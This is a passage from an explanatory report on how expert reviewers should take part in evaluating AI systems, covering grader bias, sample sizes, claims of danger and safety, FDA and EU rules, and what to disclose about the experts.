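Miss rates could easily differ this much. The grader may belong to the same model family as A and share its false beliefs, or A may err mainly by leaving things out, which graders are bad at noticing. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on tests in which people try to make models misbehave, argues more generally that applying the same procedure to both systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement.

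A ranking of two systems by reported error rate is safer when the gap between them is large. Suppose earlier expert checks showed that the grader catches between 60% and 80% of the errors in either system's answers. The ranking can then be wrong only if the higher reported rate is less than a third above the lower one. Apart from chance, reported rates of 6% and 9% would show which system makes fewer errors on these cases, but 6.0% and 6.4% would not.

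Experts would need to mark about 1,100 responses from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the true 2-point difference in the table, even if the evaluator combined their marks with a very large number of automated ones. At five minutes per response, marking both sets would take roughly 180 hours.

### Error rates and severity

When an evaluator reports the error rate of a single system, the figure includes all of the grader's bias. Having experts grade a random sample of the answers can remove that bias. This usually takes at least a few hundred answers, because a grader no better than the system it grades can at most halve the number experts must grade. Rare errors require thousands, because finding no errors in *n* answers only shows, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

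The corrected rate still applies only to the cases in the test. Before a utility can claim the same rate for next winter's outage requests, planners need to confirm that the test includes such requests in roughly the right proportions.

Without experts, an evaluator can only describe an error and leave readers to judge how severe the harm would be. Experts can save time by rating kinds of error instead of single responses. If an assistant makes 1,000 errors of 40 kinds, three engineers need to give 120 ratings instead of 3,000. They would have to split a kind in two when the harm depends on circumstances, such as whether the same wrong estimate is made for a heavily loaded line or on a quiet night.

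One rater is not enough to judge severity, since even the three psychiatrists who had practised together barely agreed on it. Experts also need to help write the scale. Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University warned at a workshop that teams often leave domain experts out of defining what to measure and get misleading evaluations as a result (National Academies, *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight*, 2025).

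### Showing danger and showing safety

One confirmed failure is enough to show that a system can fail dangerously. If an assistant approves an outage that would violate the N-1 criterion, and an engineer confirms the violation by calculation, the finding stands no matter how many good responses the assistant gives. To show that a system is not dangerous, an evaluator has to rule out both failures in untested cases and failures that the grader missed.

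The two claims therefore need experts to read different responses. False alarms could undermine a claim of danger, and experts can weed them out by reading the responses the grader flagged. A claim of safety could be undermined by errors the grader missed, so experts need to read the responses it passed.

In the engineers' example, the grader flagged 800 of 10,000 responses. If engineers read a random 100 of those and confirmed 88, the evaluator could claim that at least 7% of all responses were unsafe, give or take half a point. The true rate was 10%, so the claim would be true but would understate the problem. The sample gives no upper limit, because no engineer has read any of the 9,200 unflagged responses.

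Claims of danger can also fail to hold. An assistant's bad advice about a stopped stirrer matters little at a plant where an interlock has already shut the feed valve. A confirmed failure doesn't show that the system fails more often than people do. People make mistakes without AI too, as when E.ON Netz staff approved an insecure outage. A high score on a knowledge test isn't a confirmed failure, so two groups could read similar chemistry scores in opposite ways.

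The claim that a system is "safe enough for this use" requires the largest inference. It assumes that the test cases resemble the use, that the measured error rate is right, that the severity ratings are right, that people will act on the responses as expected, and that no update will change the system. If an evaluator is 90% sure of each assumption, and the five are independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 59%. If one fails, the system may still be safe, but the evaluation no longer shows that it is.

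Test questions alone cannot cover all five. According to *Reality Check* (2025), benchmarks can measure how often a system produces the most accurate answer, but determining whether a tool is valuable to its users requires testing that extends to real settings. The minimum expert input for a claim of safety therefore includes supervised first use.

Experts alone cannot establish that a system is safe enough to use. They can estimate, for example, that an assistant will make one severe error in 10,000 responses, but the people responsible for the consequences must decide whether a utility should accept that rate. Those people also have to consider how often planners make such errors without the assistant. An expert who declares a system safe enough has made that decision for them, usually without stating what level of harm seemed acceptable.

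### What the FDA asks for

Medical AI is often tested against a reference standard set by clinicians, such as the joint verdict of three radiologists on each scan. The FDA's draft guideline *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) describes what manufacturers should submit when they want to sell a device that uses AI. It covers data management and validation, and recommends collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant groups of patients similarly.

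The FDA's draft guidance is not binding. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. The draft therefore can't require a certain number of clinicians for a reference standard, although FDA staff can decide that the evidence for a device is too weak.

The FDA later put the final version on the B-list, the lower-priority part of its planned guidance. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

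In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and asked for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, describes the approach as competency-based. The FDA paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Someone with clinical knowledge has to rate the severity of that harm for each device.

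The agency has relaxed its oversight of tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review, according to *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The expert check then happens when a clinician uses the tool rather than during its evaluation. A physician has a fair chance of spotting a wrong dose on the screen but is less likely to notice a missing step, which is the usual kind of severe error in NOHARM.

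### What the EU code asks for

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the field in which the risk arises. The chapter covers the most advanced models and large-scale risks, such as help with chemical or biological attacks.

The Code gives three indications that someone is qualified:

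- a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk
- a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new

These three criteria apply to both technical expertise and knowledge of the field, so someone who wrote a popular multiple-choice test on chemical weapons could qualify without having worked in a laboratory. Years of practical experience seem the most useful of the three for judging whether a procedure would work.

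Companies that sign the Code must also bring in independent outside evaluators with significant expertise in the risk, with two exceptions. Under one of them, a company may go ahead without these evaluators if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody suitable. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This is sensible because a company can't count the absence of experts as evidence of safety.

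A company can also skip the outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. This result could reverse if the benchmark underrates the new model more than the old one. To limit this danger, the Code also requires a wide safety margin and no known difference that would materially raise the risk.

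Companies must report on all this to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's web edition, requires a company to explain how it scored each evaluation and why it chose its outside evaluators, and to attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. If 5% of the responses are dangerous, five random ones will include no dangerous responses 77% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more. But the reporting duties for evaluations do not mention how far the experts agreed.

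The Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

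Even so, companies keep a lot of discretion. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that their biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The safety chapter also applies only to the models themselves, not to an outage assistant or medical chatbot that another company builds on one of them.

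### The cost of waiting for experts

While experts review a system, patients and planners do without a tool that might help them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Experts may also be judging a system that would take over part of their work. Physicians on a licensing board, such as the Utah board that called for suspending AI prescription renewals, have a stake in who may prescribe, whether or not their concerns are valid.

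Delaying a release can lead to harm, but so can releasing a bad system. Suppose a medical assistant handles 1,000 requests a day. For every 10,000 requests, it prevents 10 serious harms but causes 4 if it is a good version and 20 if it is a bad one. Over 30 days, the good version prevents 18 more harms than it causes, while the bad version causes 30 more than it prevents.

If a month's review can tell the two versions apart, and people would notice the bad one after a month of use anyway, the review is worth doing when the chance of having the bad version is above 37.5%. But slow or scattered harms can go unnoticed for much longer. If noticing them would take a year, a 5% chance is enough to justify the review.

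Ten physicians could read 5,000 responses in about a week of full-time work. If they catch 60% of serious errors, they should find about one in the good version's responses and six in the bad version's, which is usually enough to distinguish the two. Recruiting the physicians and writing the cases takes longer, but an evaluator can do both while the developer is still building the system.

A developer can publish the narrower claims without waiting for experts, and can start with uses where errors do little harm. At the workshop that the National Academies recorded, Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research argued that some information about a potentially significant risk is far better than none. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce itself warns against poor calibration "in either direction" and wants patient safety and clinician oversight to be central to the rules.

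An evaluator can test whether experts are protecting their profession by mixing physicians' responses with the system's, in the same format and without names. The scores will show whether the panel marks the system down for mistakes that it forgives in colleagues, unless the AI's style reveals which responses are its own. It also helps to ask the experts to support each rating with a reason that someone outside the profession can check against a source or a calculation.

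### What to disclose about the experts

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) draws on a review of 52 studies of recommended evaluation practice, which found broad agreement that reporting is a weak point. For readers to judge which of the six claims an evaluation supports, its report should disclose:

- how many experts took part, their fields and years of practice, who chose and paid them, and any ties to the developer
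- which tasks they did: writing cases, setting answers, rating severity, grading responses or checking the automated grader
- how many responses they read, how the evaluator selected these, and how many the experts left unfinished
- whether they could see the system's name, the grader's marks or one another's ratings
- how far they agreed on each question before any discussion, with a separate figure for the responses that at least one of them failed
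- how the evaluator combined ratings when they disagreed
- the grader's miss and false-alarm rates against the experts, separately for each system
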